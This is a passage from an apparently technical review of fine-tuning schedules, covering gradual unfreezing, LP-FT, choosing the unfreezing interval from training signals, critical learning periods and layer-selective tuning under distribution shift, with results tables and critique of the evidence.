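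The first half of that claim is well supported, at least for these adapters. The highest frozen layer usually has the largest trace when a layer is due to be unfrozen. That doesn't show that the large trace improves transfer to other languages. FUN produces almost the same order as gradual unfreezing, so it would score about the same whatever made that order work. The cases where the two orders differ are more informative, and they don't favour choosing layers by trace. Gradual unfreezing had a slightly higher cross-lingual average than FUN in all eight combinations of model and test set, by 0.04 to 0.70 points. The gap was widest with XLM-R, where FUN strayed further from the top-down order. With XLM-R, FUN did better in English on all four test sets, so a choice based on English data would have favoured FUN.

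The ten-schedule experiment has a similar weakness. Changing the order changes the trace, how long each adapter trains, and which features the head is first trained on, and any of these could affect transfer. The runs were also grouped by final score before their curves were compared, the settings were chosen for their sensitivity to order, and no correlation coefficient is given to show how consistent the pattern is.

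The curve may be higher under gradual unfreezing partly because of how the average is taken. The orders in which FUN unfreezes adapters show that upper adapters tend to have larger traces than lower ones. Early in gradual unfreezing, the average covers only the upper adapters, whereas under standard training it covers all 12. The average would therefore be higher under gradual unfreezing even if each adapter had the same trace under both schedules.

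A direct test would change the trace without changing the unfreezing order, for example by adding a loss term that raises or lowers the trace, and then measure accuracy in other languages. Liu and colleagues suggest such a term as future work. They note that the existing penalty on the trace relies on a learning rate about a tenth of the best one, while adapters need a high rate, so the penalty can't simply be added to their method.

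## How long to keep layers frozen

Gradual unfreezing (GU) helped XLM-R in new languages but slightly lowered T5's scores on familiar data. The experiments differed in the unfreezing interval k, the number of training steps between unfreezing one set of layers and the next. Raffel and colleagues unfroze T5's layers at even intervals throughout fine-tuning, so the lowest layers trained only during the last twelfth. Liu and colleagues, whose longest interval was 1,000 steps, speculated that GU might not hurt full fine-tuning if all the layers were unfrozen early. Liu and Gurevych then measured how k affects in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

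### Sweeping the unfreezing interval

They divided each network into blocks of one or more layers and varied k from a single step to an even division of training among the blocks, as with T5. They compared each value with standard training, in which everything trains from the start, in three settings:

- **Training from scratch.** A ResNet-18 with random weights learns MNIST, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The OOD test uses copies of the test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths.
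- **Fine-tuning on one visual domain.** A ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet trains on one style of image, such as clip art, and the test uses the other styles. Office-Home has four styles and 65 categories, and DomainNet has six styles and 345 categories.
- **Adapting to a task in English.** LoRA adapters on XLM-R train on English question answering or on MNLI, and the test uses other languages.

In all three, short intervals raised OOD accuracy and barely changed ID accuracy, while long ones lowered both. On the two CIFAR datasets, ID accuracy fell quickly once k passed 800 to 1,000 steps, while OOD accuracy was still rising. The interval with the best OOD accuracy can therefore reduce ID accuracy.

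The largest OOD gains in the sweep were 2.72 points on DomainNet and 4.30 on Office-Home, where the best k was 50 steps. Finding those values of k required OOD scores, so Liu and Gurevych also looked for a signal during training that would indicate a good k.

### Sharpness

They tracked the Fisher trace and two versions of sharpness, which is the amount by which the training loss L rises when the weights w move slightly. Leaving out an optional scaling of individual weights, the definitions are

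S_avg = E_δ[L(w − δ)] − L(w), with each entry of δ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ,

S_worst = max L(w − δ) − L(w), over all δ no longer than ρ.

They set ρ to 0.01 and used 15 random draws for the average. At a minimum of the loss, S_avg is roughly ρ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and S_worst is roughly ρ²/2 times the largest curvature. For a loss with a curvature of 1 in each of 1,000 directions, S_avg would be about 0.05 and S_worst about 0.00005.

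When Liu and Gurevych trained from scratch, gradual unfreezing improved OOD accuracy even though it raised sharpness and the Fisher trace early in training. Many researchers associate low sharpness (flat minima) with good generalisation. Sharpness and the Fisher trace stayed high for longer when layers were kept frozen for longer. They also rose on MNIST with bottom-up unfreezing and with linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT). With the pretrained ViT, the early curves were inconsistent.

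In an earlier workshop version of *Early Period of Training Impacts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Liu and Gurevych suggested that higher sharpness early in training may be beneficial. In the full paper, they claim only that low early sharpness does not guarantee the best OOD results. This fits the data better, since the height of the early sharpness curve did not predict OOD accuracy.

### Choosing k from training signals

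In standard training, all three measures change rapidly at first and then settle. Liu and Gurevych proposed releasing layers soon after the rapid phase ends:

1. Train the head alone and record one of the measures every 10 steps.
2. Find the end of the initial rapid change.
3. Smooth the rest of the curve with a moving average over 3 or 8 readings.
4. Take the first point at which the smoothed curve changes by 2% or less. The step number there is k̂.
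5. Run gradual unfreezing with an interval of k̂ steps.

The rule needs no OOD data. It effectively starts with a short probing stage, which ends when the head's training stabilises. It then reuses the same interval for every later block without checking whether the measure has stabilised again.

A first check on MNIST used ten values of k just below the end of the rapid phase and ten just above it. Median OOD accuracy was 52.7% for the lower values and higher for the others, while ID accuracy was almost the same for both groups.

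The next table compares the gains from the rule with the Fisher trace to the best gains in the sweep. The scores are OOD accuracy, or F1 for XQuAD and MLQA, with the spread between runs where Liu and Gurevych report it.

| OOD test | Standard training | GU with k̂ | Gain | Best gain in sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, corrupted | 33.36 ± 10.81 | 54.12 ± 10.23 | 20.76 | 30.63 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 72.36 ± 0.63 | 73.56 ± 0.45 | 1.20 | 3.25 |
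| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 45.10 ± 0.39 | 45.82 ± 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.78 |
| DomainNet | 35.34 | 37.86 | 2.52 | 2.72 |
| XQuAD | 68.72 ± 0.85 | 70.70 ± 0.27 | 1.98 | 1.73 (with MLQA) |
| MLQA | 56.27 ± 0.80 | 58.47 ± 0.21 | 2.20 | 1.73 (with XQuAD) |
| XNLI | 71.84 ± 0.52 | 72.49 ± 0.42 | 0.65 | 2.26 |

The rule achieved nearly all of the available gain on DomainNet, but less than half on the CIFAR datasets and XNLI. The gains on CIFAR-100 and XNLI were about as large as the spread between runs. On question answering, the rule beat the sweep's reported maximum, probably because the sweep skipped the best values of k. ID accuracy fell by 0.15 to 0.30 points on the three small image datasets and rose slightly in English.

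Liu and Gurevych also compared k̂ with ten randomly chosen values of k for each training set. With the Fisher trace, the rule beat the random value 83% of the time when training from scratch, 80% across languages and 90% on DomainNet. Random values are fairly easy to beat if they include the long intervals that hurt performance everywhere. With sharpness, the rule beat random values only 40% to 45% of the time across languages, so choosing k at random would have been at least as good.

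The sharpness readings for XLM-R are also hard to interpret. S_worst can't be negative, because its definition allows δ = 0, but the estimates on question answering were negative, and Liu and Gurevych plotted their absolute values. On a VGG-11 image network trained from scratch, the Fisher trace gave a k̂ of 250 steps and the two sharpness measures gave 960 and 1,010. The k̂ from worst-case sharpness led to slightly lower OOD accuracy than standard training (71.47% against 71.63%).

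### How short a short freeze is

Liu and Gurevych describe their intervention as acting early in training. The last column gives the share of training that had passed when the lowest block started to train, estimated from their batch sizes and numbers of epochs.

| Training data | k̂ (Fisher trace) | Steps until every block trains | Total steps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 260 | 1,300 | 78,200 | 2% |
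| CIFAR-100 | 230 | 1,150 | 78,200 | 1% |
| MNIST | 210 | 1,050 | 4,700 | 22% |
| MNLI (XLM-R) | 790 | 8,700 | 46,000 | 19% |
| Question answering (XLM-R) | 1,310 | 14,400 | 41,000 | 35% |

On CIFAR-10, the chosen interval between unfreezing steps is 1/60 as long as it would be if training were divided evenly among the blocks. On question answering, where the rule worked well, the interval is more than a third as long as an even division would give, and some adapters stay frozen for a third of the run. The question-answering schedule therefore follows a weaker version of the advice to finish unfreezing early.

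The sweep supports the suggestion that T5's layers stayed frozen for too long, since dividing training evenly hurt both ID and OOD accuracy in all three settings. But it didn't include full fine-tuning of a text model, so it doesn't show that a shorter interval would have helped T5. Earlier results on BERT are mixed. Long intervals lowered accuracy in Yang and Ma's experiments, but FinBERT improved even though its lowest layer stayed frozen for the first four of six epochs.

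### Gains without pretrained features

The ResNet-18 in the first setting starts from random weights, so it has no pretrained features to forget or distort. Its gains from gradual unfreezing must therefore come from some other effect. Preserving good features may still explain part of the benefit for pretrained networks, and Liu and Gurevych suspect that it does for the ViT.

The size of the gain may depend on the learning rate, since at a high rate gradual unfreezing protects most of the network from large early updates. When Liu and Gurevych cut the learning rate to a tenth, the largest gain on corrupted MNIST fell from 30.63 points to 4.06. The gain on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.25 to 1.46, though on CIFAR-100 it rose slightly, from 1.78 to 2.10. At the original rate, a deeper ResNet-34 scored 99.24% on clean digits but 10.04% on corrupted ones, which is about chance. The best k raised accuracy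 on corrupted digits to 46.80%. Most of the MNIST gain therefore seems to come from fixing a training set-up that was unusually fragile under shift.

Freezing layers seems to help by more than just making the steps smaller, because an ordinary warm-up, which starts all layers at a low learning rate, helps less. Liu and Gurevych trained at a fifth or a tenth of the target rate for the first k steps and then switched to the full rate. With the best k, this raised OOD accuracy by 1.31 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.67 on Office-Home, less than half the best gains from gradual unfreezing. A warm-up with more than one stage might close some of the gap.

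Liu and Gurevych propose a second explanation, based on how well each batch represents the whole training set. They measured gradient similarity,

GS = (1/|B|) Σ_b (g_b · ĝ) / (‖g_b‖ ‖ĝ‖),

where g_b is the gradient on batch b, ĝ is the gradient on all the training data and |B| is the number of batches. A value of 1 means that every batch pulls the weights in the same direction as the full dataset. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, gradual unfreezing with k = 100 gave higher similarity than standard training at first, especially in the upper layers. The difference later disappeared. In their view, better-aligned gradients keep the network from fitting quirks of individual batches and from learning spurious features at a stage when such features can have lasting effects.

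Higher similarity could also be a by-product of freezing. Training a head on fixed features is a much simpler problem than training a whole network, and the similarity between batches may be higher for that reason alone. Changing the similarity without freezing anything, for instance by using larger batches, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

The link with spurious features was tested on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background of a photograph usually matches the type of bird. A network that relies on the background fails on the rare mismatched photographs. With a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, average accuracy was 96.88% under both methods, but accuracy on the worst group of photographs rose from 56.93% to 58.29% with gradual unfreezing.

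Liu and Gurevych take this as confirmation, but a difference of 1.36 points over four runs, with no reported spread, is weak evidence. In addition, the Waterbirds network was pretrained, while the gradients were measured in training from scratch, so the two results don't show one mechanism in the same network.

### Critical learning periods

Biologists use the term "critical period" for a stage of early life in which a temporary problem, such as a cataract, can cause permanent damage. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found something similar in image networks. They trained networks on blurred CIFAR-10 images for varying numbers of epochs, then on sharp ones for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times higher than without it. Temporarily turning the images upside down or shuffling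 the labels had no lasting effect. During normal training, the Fisher trace rose quickly, then fell while accuracy was still improving slightly. The network was most sensitive to blur when the trace was high.

The effect of methods that help generalisation can also depend on when they are applied. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, applied weight decay, which penalises large weights, during different parts of a 200-epoch run. Using it for only about the first 100 epochs worked as well as using it throughout. Starting it 50 epochs late and keeping it on until the end raised the test error from 5% to 7%.

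These experiments make it plausible that freezing layers for a few hundred steps could change the final network. But they all measured ID accuracy, and their time scales are much longer. On CIFAR-10, gradual unfreezing with k̂ ends after just over three epochs, while the critical periods last 40 to 100 epochs. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) attributes critical periods mainly to the depth of the network and the structure of the data, so their length may differ between settings.

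The height of the Fisher trace is no more reliable here than it was across languages. Golatkar and colleagues found that weight decay raised the peak and improved accuracy, whereas *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020) linked a high early peak to worse accuracy.

Timing may account for some of the disagreement. Liu and Gurevych trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the Fisher trace. Applying the penalty from the start raised ID accuracy from 84.45% to 85.39%. Delaying it by 1,000 to 3,000 steps reduced this gain slightly but improved accuracy on corrupted images. So in this small test, OOD results were best when the trace was allowed to be high at first and then reduced.

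The damage from critical periods is also less permanent than it first seemed. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) reproduced the blur experiment, but reset the learning rate to its initial value when training switched to sharp images. This removed most of the damage. When the network was instead trained on only 1,000 images early on, the reset removed the damage entirely.

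When the learning rate decays during training, a layer unfrozen late receives only small updates. Liu and Gurevych trained XLM-R with a linearly decaying rate, so decay may have contributed to its poor results at long unfreezing intervals. It can't be the only cause, because long freezes also hurt their image networks, which used a constant rate.

Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, also use a training signal to decide when to end an early intervention: the cosine distance between the current and initial weights. They scale this distance and the number of epochs to a common range, fit a line to each five-epoch window, and treat the critical period as over when the slope reaches 45°. Stopping compute-heavy data augmentation at that point cut training time by up to 59.67% with a negligible loss of ID accuracy. Like Liu and Gurevych's 2% threshold, the 45° threshold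 came from early experiments, not theory.

### Unfreezing schedules since 2025

Recent practice ranges from very short freezes to very long ones. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of backbones on ultrasound images, trains the head alone for 1,000 steps, then unfreezes the backbone with a warm-up. The top quarter of the backbone trains at no more than 1% of the head's learning rate, and the bottom quarter at about 0.7%. *Dante* (2026), a tool for medical image segmentation, unfreezes layers at intervals of 10% of training, and the whole network is training by the 75% mark. This is close to the T5 schedule, which would be inadvisable, going by Liu and Gurevych's sweep. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, concludes that no schedule is optimal everywhere and calls for adaptive ones.

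Longer freezes have also done better in direct comparisons. *Reconstructing hadronically decaying tau leptons with a jet foundation model* (2025) adapted a model of particle jets using 2,000 training examples and unfroze the backbone at one of four points in a 100-epoch run. Unfreezing it about halfway worked better than training it from the start or keeping it frozen throughout. But fifty epochs of 2,000 jets is 100,000 examples, fewer than the 166,000 images that the ResNet-18 saw on CIFAR-10 before its last block began training. A freeze can therefore look long or short depending on whether it is counted in epochs, steps or share of training, and it is unclear which measure transfers best between datasets.

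*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) supports keeping the backbone frozen until the new parts have converged. A text-embedding model with LoRA has to pick the correct next state of a planning problem from 12,000 to 46,000 candidates. The figures below are the percentage of first choices that were correct, averaged over three planning domains and three runs.

| Training | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
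|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 25.6 | 3.8 |
| LoRA from the start | 39.6 | 6.2 |
| Head to convergence, then LoRA | 41.7 | 9.3 |

Training the head first added 2.1 points on interpolation and 3.1 on extrapolation, where the gain was a 50% increase over the score with LoRA from the start. In one of the three domains, using LoRA from the start did worse than keeping the backbone frozen, because the adapters trained against a head that had not yet converged.

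*Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains* (2026) adapts an image-captioning model. Staged fine-tuning, with a frozen phase and a separate learning-rate schedule for each phase, underperformed. Freezing is the most likely cause, because a control run with the same learning rates but no freezing scored about the same as ordinary fine-tuning at a low rate on two of three datasets (0.4789 against 0.4788 on satellite images) and slightly lower on the third. A captioning model, like T5, already has a trained output layer, so a frozen phase has no random head to prepare.

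Other methods base the schedule on the data or the training run instead of a fixed interval. *ADAPTOOD* (2026), a method for heart recordings, estimates how far the new data differ from the pretraining data and uses this to set how many top layers to unfreeze. The estimate compares only pretraining and fine-tuning data, so it gives little information about test data from a third source. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a signal much like Liu and Gurevych's, but to freeze layers rather than unfreeze them. It computes δᵀFδ for each layer, where δ is the layer's weight update and F its Fisher matrix, and treats layers in which this quantity has stopped changing as candidates for freezing.

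In *Come Together, But Not Right Now*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe CoTo, which switches LoRA adapters on at random. At each step, every layer's adapter is active with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first 75% of training. An inactive adapter takes no part in the computation, whereas a frozen layer in gradual unfreezing still processes the input. The researchers tested CoTo on Llama language models much larger than XLM-R. When LLaMA-2-7B was trained on one set of maths problems and tested on the GSM8K benchmark, adding CoTo to ordinary LoRA raised accuracy from 42.08% to 55.85%. Over eight common-sense tests, it raised average accuracy from 77.61% to 80.63%.

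The gain again depends on the learning rate. With LoRA-Pro, a variant of LoRA, CoTo raised GSM8K accuracy from 40.91% to 56.25% at a rate of 0.0002, from 55.85% to 57.16% at 0.0001, and only from 55.70% to 55.83% at 0.00005. As with the ResNet on MNIST, the schedule helped most when the rate was too high for ordinary training, and lowering the rate without the schedule gave most of the same gain.

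## Whether the last layers should always come first

Gradual unfreezing (GU) and linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) both start training at the output end of the network. Howard and Ruder justified this order by arguing that the last layers hold the least general knowledge. On XLM-R, top-down unfreezing did better than random orders and nearly the same as ranking layers by Fisher trace, but those tests covered only changes of language. Experiments on images show that the best layers to train depend on the kind of shift.

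Any schedule has to train a new head, but researchers can test whether the upper backbone layers need to change more than the lower ones, and whether the head should take its input from the last layer.

### Training one block at a time

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, studied what happens when only one block of a network trains and the rest stays frozen. They first trained each network on a large source dataset. They then tuned it on a small labelled dataset from a different target distribution, ranging from 400 images for Waterbirds to 5,000 for ImageNet-C. The classes stayed the same, so the network kept its trained head. They compared three kinds of shift:

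- **Input-level:** the target images have corruptions such as blur or noise (CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C).
- **Feature-level:** the classes contain different subtypes (Living-17 and Entity-30).
- **Output-level:** the relation between features and labels changes. In CIFAR-Flip, class 0 becomes class 9, class 1 becomes class 8, and so on. In Waterbirds and CelebA (portraits labelled by hair colour), the target data break a correlation present in the source data.

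The table gives accuracy on new target images. The best block is the one that did best on held-out target data.

| Shift | Dataset | No tuning | Best block | Full fine-tuning (FT) | GU, top down | GU, bottom up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | CIFAR-C | 52.6 | 82.8 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 80.5 |
| Input | ImageNet-C | 18.2 | 51.6 | 50.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| Feature | Living-17 | 80.7 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
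| Feature | Entity-30 | 58.6 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 77.8 | 69.9 |
| Output | CIFAR-Flip | 0.0 | 93.8 | 85.9 | 84.3 | 81.9 |
| Output | Waterbirds | 31.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| Output | CelebA | 27.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 78.5 | 71.9 |

Tuning only the first block worked best for input-level shifts, only a middle block for feature-level shifts, and only the last layer for output-level shifts. The gain from tuning the best block instead of the full network ranged from 0.4 points on Living-17, which is within the margin of error, to 7.9 points on CIFAR-Flip. Gradual unfreezing from the top down did worse than full fine-tuning on all seven datasets. Unfreezing from the bottom up beat top-down unfreezing on the two corruption datasets but did worse on the other five, which fits the pattern for single blocks.

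The pattern also held for a CLIP vision transformer on Living-17. Tuning the third of its four layer groups gave 86.1%, against 77.3% for full fine-tuning and 72.6% for tuning the last layer alone. The advantage depends on having little target data. On CIFAR-C, first-block tuning's lead over full fine-tuning narrowed as the target set grew.

Lee and colleagues also adapted networks without labels using MEMO, which adjusts the weights so that the network gives confident, consistent predictions for altered copies of a test image. When the adjustments carried over from one CIFAR-C test image to the next, updating only the first layer raised accuracy from 67.8% to 75.4%, while updating all layers raised it to 69.7%. On ImageNet-C, updating all layers reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

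### Why the best layer depends on the shift

For a two-layer network f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), where φ is the ReLU function, Lee and colleagues show that some shifts can be corrected in only one of the layers. Suppose the network fits the source data perfectly and a corruption turns each input x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the corruption, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing only the head v may not be enough. If A reverses the sign of every input and all the features were positive before the corruption, the ReLU sets them all to zero, and no head can recover the labels.

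The reverse holds when the inputs stay the same and every label y becomes ty. Multiplying the head by t corrects this exactly. Changing only B can fail when t = −1 and the head has only positive weights, because such a head can't produce a negative output from ReLU features.

These examples concern what each layer can express. A separate theorem shows that full fine-tuning can do worse than first-layer tuning when target data are scarce, even though it can express everything first-layer tuning can. The theorem assumes that the network is linear, that half of the target inputs lie in directions missing from the source data, and that there are enough target examples to cover these new directions but not the old ones.

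For example, a network might have one feature, a head v = 1 and backbone weights b = (0.6, 0.4, 0.1), where the true weights are (0.6, 0.4, 0.5). Source training covered only the first two axes, so those weights are correct and the third is left over from initialisation. The target examples cover only the first and third axes. First-layer tuning raises the third weight to 0.5, which makes the network correct on all three axes. Full fine-tuning fits the same examples by changing both v and b. Since v² − ‖b‖² stays constant, v ends at about 1.08, and the prediction on the second axis becomes 0.43 instead of the correct 0.40.

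In the linear theory behind LP-FT, full fine-tuning does damage because the head starts out wrong, but here it damages a head that starts out right. The theorem guarantees only that the error is above zero, so it doesn't explain the size of the gaps on real images.

### Choosing layers automatically

Finding the best block by trial takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues tested two criteria that need only one run for a given setting. Auto-RGN computes the relative gradient norm of each set of weights θ with gradient g:

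RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖.

At each epoch, Auto-RGN takes the ratio of each layer's gradient norm to its parameter norm, rescales these ratios to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies each layer's learning rate by the result. Layers with small relative gradients therefore hardly change. Auto-SNR divides the squared mean of each gradient across examples by its variance, and freezes layers where this ratio falls below a threshold.

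Auto-RGN matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, with gains of up to 1.8 points. It still trailed fine-tuning only the best block by 6.1 points on CIFAR-Flip and 4.0 on CelebA. Auto-SNR was unreliable and scored only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip.

To show that an automatic choice of layers is good, a study has to compare it with other choices of the same size. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) reports a test of all 35 ways to pick three of the seven layer groups in an image classifier. The combination picked by a diagnostic ranked 11th, no better than chance (p = 0.31). All 35 results were within about 0.2 points of the original accuracy, so the choice of layers hardly mattered in that network, which was tested without distribution shift.

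Real shifts can also affect several parts of a network at once. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, tested five robot-control models that take camera images and written instructions as input. To estimate how much each region needed to adapt, they fine-tuned each region alone and measured how far its weights moved relative to their original size. In all five models, changes in appearance mostly affected the vision encoder, and reworded instructions mostly affected the language backbone.

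When the shifts were combined in simulation, tuning only the most affected region did badly. With the largest model, it succeeded on 56.1% of attempts, compared with 62.4% for LoRA spread evenly over the network with the same number of trainable weights. Dividing those weights between regions by estimated need raised success to 73.4%. Tuning a single region is therefore most useful when one kind of shift dominates.

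### Shifts seen and unseen during training

Surgical fine-tuning trains on labelled examples from the shifted distribution, and Lee and colleagues also used target data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. LP-FT and GU normally have to generalise to a shift that is absent from the training data. When a network is tuned on blurred photographs, the gradients push its first layers to compensate for blur. The loss doesn't reward that compensation if the network trains only on sharp photographs, and changing the first layers may just fit them more closely to sharp images.

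The results on surgical fine-tuning therefore apply more directly to differences between pretraining and fine-tuning data than to corruption at test time. If the new task has labelled but unusual images, such as X-rays, the lower layers may need to change first to process them properly. The results don't show that gradual unfreezing should run from the bottom up when the test shift is corruption.

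In a test that falls between the two settings, Syed and colleagues adapted a physical robot arm with 20 examples per shift, then changed the scene again and tested it without retraining. Across five such scenes, the robot succeeded in 39 of 150 attempts after full fine-tuning, 60 after ordinary LoRA and 91 after LoRA allocated across regions by estimated need. Full fine-tuning probably did worse partly because it overfitted, since it updated 7.5 billion weights over the same ten epochs as the other methods. The improvement over ordinary LoRA suggests that the choice of regions can help beyond the training scene, although the gains over the strongest competing LoRA method were too small to be significant in any single scene.

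### Freezing the embedding layer

Direct evidence supports protecting the lowest layer when the shift is unseen. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which has the same first author as the LP-FT paper, compared two optimisers on seven pretrained models and five shifted datasets. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient or a running average of it. AdamW also divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so weights with consistently large gradients move less than they would under SGD. Averaged over models and datasets, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was 72.0% with SGD and 76.0% with AdamW.

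The two optimisers differed most on newer models such as vision transformers. In these models, the embedding layer, which turns patches of pixels into the network's first features, had much larger gradients than the other pretrained layers at the start of fine-tuning. With one learning rate for all layers, SGD either changes this layer too much or the others too little.

Freezing the embedding layer raised SGD's average OOD accuracy to 76.7%, although the layer holds only 0.7% of the weights in a ViT-B/16. Freezing it under AdamW made little difference (76.5%), as expected if AdamW already protects it. On Living-17, however, whose photographs come from ImageNet, models pretrained on ImageNet usually did better with SGD when the layer was not frozen.

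To find the cause of the large gradients, Kumar and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet-50 architecture with AdamW and with SGD. The embedding layer had larger gradients than the other layers after AdamW pretraining and smaller ones after SGD pretraining. Replacing the first layer with the patch-based design of newer models had little effect on this pattern. The lowest layer may therefore need protection more because the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers differ than because its features are general.

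They also tested both schedules on a CLIP ViT-B/16. Each score is an average over the five datasets.

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FT with SGD | 90.0 | 67.9 |
| FT with SGD, embedding frozen | 92.1 | 75.9 |
| FT with AdamW | 92.1 | 76.0 |
| GU | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| LP-FT with SGD | 91.2 | 75.0 |
| LP-FT with AdamW | 92.2 | 75.7 |
| LP-FT with SGD, embedding frozen | 92.1 | 77.5 |

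LP-FT gained 7.1 OOD points and GU gained 8.3 over full fine-tuning with SGD. Over full fine-tuning with AdamW, GU gained 0.2 and LP-FT with AdamW lost 0.3. So on this backbone, changing the optimiser or freezing one small layer gave most of the benefit of either schedule. The SGD baseline was unstable, with a 90% confidence interval of ±18.0 points on DomainNet. LP-FT with a frozen embedding did best, which suggests that probing first and freezing the bottom layer can complement each other.

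GU also needed its own learning-rate schedule, which started about 42 times higher than its final value and decayed exponentially. With an ordinary cosine schedule, it did about as well as full fine-tuning or worse.

The two kinds of study reached opposite recommendations for the embedding layer of a CLIP ViT-B/16 on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals. Lee and colleagues tuned only that layer on 100 labelled images from a new hospital, which raised accuracy there from 86.2% to 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for tuning every layer. Kumar and colleagues froze the layer while training on the original hospitals, which raised accuracy on a new hospital from 86.8% to 94.3% without using any images from it.

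These results are compatible because changing the embedding layer helps if the training images show what the new slides look like and can hurt otherwise. Some of the gain from tuning may also have come from repairing damage that SGD did during source training. When Lee and colleagues used AdamW throughout, the network scored 96.2% before it was trained on any labelled images from the new hospital, and tuning the embedding layer added only 0.7 points.

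This also makes gradient size less useful as a guide. Auto-RGN gives higher learning rates to layers with large relative gradients, which in models pretrained with AdamW would include the embedding layer. On an unseen shift, it could therefore raise the learning rate of a layer that is best kept frozen.

### Probing intermediate layers

LP-FT assumes that the last layer's features are a good starting point for the head. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* by training linear heads on 11 image datasets at every depth of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The last layers worked well on datasets similar to the pretraining data, but did worse than the intermediate layers as the data became less similar. After fine-tuning on each dataset, the last layer was best again.

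The head's position within a layer also mattered. On photographs with speckle noise, the best head placed after the activation function in a feedforward module scored 63.4%, against 59.8% for the best head on a layer's usual output. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the best head after the activation function did worse, at 85.3% against 92.1%.

In this study, "shift" means the difference between the pretraining and fine-tuning data. The heads were trained and tested on the same kind of image, so all of these scores are in-distribution in the sense used for LP-FT and GU. Odonnat and colleagues had no direct measure of the shift, so they ranked the datasets by the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which could reflect how hard the images are to classify as well as how far they are from ImageNet.

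In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze networks already trained on the task, trained new heads on the original training data, and tested them on data unlike it. For ResNets, moving the head from the last layer to the best earlier layer raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA. Features of rare groups lay further from those of the training examples in the last layer than in earlier layers, which suggests that the last layer had specialised in the training data.

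The gains were much smaller on covariate shifts, at 2 to 5 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.3 points on ImageNet-R. Uselis and Oh chose the layer using OOD validation data, so a practitioner with only ID data might not find it. On Waterbirds, however, a head on the second-to-last layer scored 86.7%, so moving the head back by one layer gave most of the gain.

LP-FT protects the backbone less when the probe fits poorly. Comparing the probe's accuracy with that of heads on earlier layers would show whether the last layers are the cause. If they are, the head could be attached to an earlier layer, or the last few layers could be trained with the head before the rest are unfrozen. GU already trains the last layers first, so the finding that upper layers adapt poorly to unfamiliar data supports its order, but it also counts against a long probe on the last layer. Neither probing study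 tested these alternatives as starting points for fine-tuning.

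## Comparison with other ways of protecting pretrained features

Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) and gradual unfreezing (GU) protect a backbone by delaying its training. Other methods train the backbone more slowly, pull it back towards its pretrained weights, or repair it after training. Some models come with a usable head, which may make probing unnecessary. The benchmarks below all test LP-FT on images, and none includes GU.

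### Three alternatives on Living-17

Kumar and colleagues compared LP-FT with three other methods on Living-17, the dataset of 17 kinds of animal, using the same MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 as in their main experiments.

- With a faster head, the head trains at ten times the backbone's learning rate, so it can become useful before the features have changed much.
- With a distance penalty, the loss includes a term that grows as the backbone's weights move away from their pretrained values. A common version of this is L2-SP.
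- In side-tuning, the backbone g stays frozen while a second network s of the same size learns beside it from random weights. The prediction is vᵀ(g(x) + s(x)).

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning (FT) | 97.1 | 77.7 |
| FT with a faster head | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| FT with a distance penalty | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| Side-tuning | 95.5 | 81.0 |
| Linear probing (LP) | 96.5 | 82.2 |
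| LP-FT | 97.8 | 82.6 |

Each alternative closed half to two-thirds of the out-of-distribution (OOD) gap between full fine-tuning and LP-FT. The penalty did no better than the others, even though Kumar and colleagues tried 30 settings for it and only 6 for LP-FT. Side-tuning had the lowest in-distribution (ID) accuracy, perhaps because its second network was trained from scratch on about 40,000 images.

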